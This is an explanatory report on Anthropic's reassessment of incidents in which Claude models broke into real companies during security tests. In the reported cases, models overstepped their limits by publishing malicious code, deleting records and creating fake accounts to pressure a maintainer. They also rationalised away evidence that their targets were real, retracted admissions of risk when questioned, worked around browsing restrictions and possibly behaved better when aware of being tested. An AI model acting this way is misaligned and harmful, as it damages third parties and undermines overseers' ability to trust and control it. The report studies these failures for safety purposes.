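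The table outlines each incident and Anthropic's two readings of it.

| Model | What happened | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but carried on, sometimes assuming that the company was part of the exercise | It assumed it had permission and almost never checked |
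| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | It believed that the internet was simulated | It explained away strong evidence that the internet was real |
| Internal research model | It broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | It stopped because it realised that the target was real | It would usually have carried on for longer |

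In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test. *Alignment* means that a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people give it. By this explanation, the models attacked real companies because Anthropic had wrongly told them they couldn't reach any. Anthropic called the models' mistake arguably reasonable, and was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

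The July report already contained some awkward evidence. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic criticised how far the model had gone, but still described the model's belief in the simulation as genuine.

### Why Anthropic reconsidered

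On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of AISI's test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection could not explain its actions there.

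By the end of August, Anthropic no longer thought the July incidents were mainly operational. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports two alignment failures as preliminary findings: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also says that the test set-up contributed, and that Anthropic did not yet know whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

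Anthropic published its full reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. It judged the behaviour misaligned and identified two failures, biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had done so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It had since studied them with four methods.

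### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers mainly read each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation and took signs of the real internet as evidence that the simulation was elaborate. When security firms' scanners installed its package, it treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the systems were real, the researchers showed separate copies of the model the responses it had received from other computers, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

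Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise the evidence, but the comparison doesn't show why it failed to do so. The researchers asked the copies whether each response was real or simulated, but nobody asked Mythos 5 this at the time. Mythos 5 had also been told, falsely, that there was no internet access, while the copies had not. Being told this could have changed how it interpreted the evidence, which could explain part of the gap. But it is a weak excuse for a model that kept finding such evidence over many hours and never systematically tested its assumption.

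The research model did test it at length and still reached the wrong conclusion. While deliberating, it labelled 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each piece alone.

The experiments with planted hints showed that models do not always write down what influences them, so a chain of thought is incomplete evidence of why a model acted. It can also be ambiguous. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. These remarks seem to show indifference to whether it was real, but they may have been only about practical matters, since none came when the model was considering a harmful action.

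### Asking follow-up questions

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at various points, added a question from a human and recorded the model's answer. This simulates what would have happened if someone had interrupted the test.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. By its 250th action the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful, and the later decline as a sign that the model's earlier steps biased its judgement.

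Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question said that its operators would not read the answer, in 27% of answers compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, but Anthropic does not consider the effect large. Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was aware of misleading anyone.

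When Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession and insisted there was no risk in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That may go too far, since a question can prompt a change of mind, but the model had no new evidence to justify a lower figure.

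The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. This follow-up strongly hints at the right answer, and language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. The concession therefore shows that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but not that it knew this during the attack.

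### Re-running edited transcripts

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. To test this without relying on the model's account of itself, the researchers edited the transcript shortly before a decision, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it still attacked.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, the same as before. This is the best evidence against the July explanation, because the model's statements about its surroundings changed without a change in its behaviour.

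The July explanation was still partly right. When the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the model had reached a live computer on the public internet, it never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 would therefore usually stop if it was certain that it would harm a real system but, unlike a careful person, not if it merely had good reason to think so.

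Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the last thing it read was a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum, a tendency to continue what it was already doing, also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

The method also changed Anthropic's view of the research model, whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July. When the researchers re-ran the transcript from the point where the model recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If that chance were the same and independent for every ten actions, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if a model that continues once tends to keep going, it might never have stopped, and Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely. The model did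 much better when its instructions allowed it to give up on a broken task without penalty. With those instructions, it always gave up within four turns when re-run from the point where it lost its original target.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the company was real. The model interacted with the company's systems in just over two-thirds of re-runs, and evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on that rate. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A firmer instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This supports a fairly benign interpretation, in which the model wrongly assumed that it had permission and would have respected a clear refusal.

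Edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original conditions. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model invented the responses from outside computers. Each re-run also began with a history of the model's earlier actions, so some of the bad behaviour may simply have continued what was already there. AI graders classified most of the results, and people could check only some of them. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

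### Examining internal activity

Finally, the researchers compared what the models wrote with the models' internal activity. They used natural language autoencoders, which turn this activity into text, and a simpler tool that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The other tool detected activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest the model may have had doubts it did not write down.

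The autoencoder also described 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's benign reading is that the phrase may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have continued its task afterwards.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, because autoencoders can produce false descriptions and the simpler tool produces only scores for single words. A description containing the word "real" is also weak evidence that the model believes something is real, because deciding between real and simulated presumably requires representing both ideas.

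### How far the new verdict goes

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both are reliable only if the model reports its reasons accurately, which the inquiry called into question. The edited transcripts are stronger evidence of why the models acted, because researchers change one thing in them and record what the model does next.

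Those experiments strongly support the charge of recklessness. The charge of biased reasoning is also well supported if it means that Mythos 5 read the evidence in a way that suited its task. The evidence that it knew it was attacking real companies and wrote otherwise is much weaker, and Anthropic says only that the model's stated confidence was "perhaps not genuine". Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An operator can partly avoid that question by asking what would have made the model stop.

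In the models' favour, Anthropic also reports that they pursued only the task they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack.

The September report still treats the open connection as the immediate cause. The connection let the models reach real companies, and the alignment failures explain why they carried on after reaching them. This change in emphasis matters because Anthropic and Irregular could have fixed a purely operational problem by sealing the tests properly, but if the models are reckless, Anthropic also has to change how it trains them.

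### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training for what had produced the biased reasoning, as OpenAI had done for the goblins, but found no single root cause. It did find that the problem was less common in its newest models. The researchers tested models in 12 simulated situations and scored their reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Claude Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

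They also searched the training records for milder examples, such as a model deciding that a shortcut was acceptable because it technically followed the rules. For Mythos 5, the share of such episodes fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% near the end. If the rewards had been teaching this habit directly, the share should have risen.

Anthropic suggests that some training tasks may still have taught its models a related habit of assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. Many of these tasks take place on imitation websites, where a model is right to conclude that nothing is real. In a small number of episodes, Mythos 5 used that assumption to excuse reckless acts, such as paying with a colleague's card. It did so more often than most other recent models, though less often as training went on.

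Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training tasks it had developed. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly lower. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

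A later experiment supports this view. Researchers resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point, where its average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2, and used a wider range of such tasks. The score fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen. The experiment shows that such tasks reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't establish what caused that reasoning or that the tasks would have prevented the break-ins.

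Anthropic also suspects that training tasks a model can win by cheating contributed. In April, before it knew of the break-ins, it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults. In the August post, it describes deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In later tests, this model attacked simulated outside systems, and none of the publicly available models tested behaved as badly. Cheating in training can therefore lead to such behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it did in Mythos 5.

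### What the tests and the first search missed

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added one, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

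The newer models' lower figures are hard to interpret. These models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was in these tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they are aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, they might not behave better outside a test.

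Anthropic's first search of its records also missed an incident. It had used an AI agent to search the 141,006 runs, but overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, which evaluates AI models. The transcripts included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, three months before the earliest incident in the July report. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

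Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. That is reassuring, although a model's stated reasoning can mislead automated review.

### METR's independent inquiry

In July Anthropic had said only that it was discussing an outside review with METR. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents. According to Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and they can extend it if both agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

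The eight weeks after the announcement ended in early November. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins, so Anthropic's September report remains the fullest account of them.

METR published two other assessments of Anthropic in the autumn, which show how much such work depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could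 help other developers move faster.

METR was allowed to disclose that redaction, so readers at least know they cannot check the main evidence. If METR's report on the break-ins has similar gaps, outsiders will have to rely on METR's judgement of whether the September explanation is right. That would still be better than relying on Anthropic alone, which had already changed its explanation once.

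### Unintended actions on public websites

On 9 October Anthropic reported some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins.

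Anthropic attributes most of these cases to *persistence*, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. This resembles the recklessness in the September report, but some of the tests and everyday work in which it occurred did not involve attacking anything. Anthropic may therefore be right that break-ins are unlikely in ordinary use, but a weaker form of the same tendency may be more widespread.

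One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted the form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip.

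*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That should prevent further false tips from such tests, but it does not explain why nobody noticed this one sooner. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.
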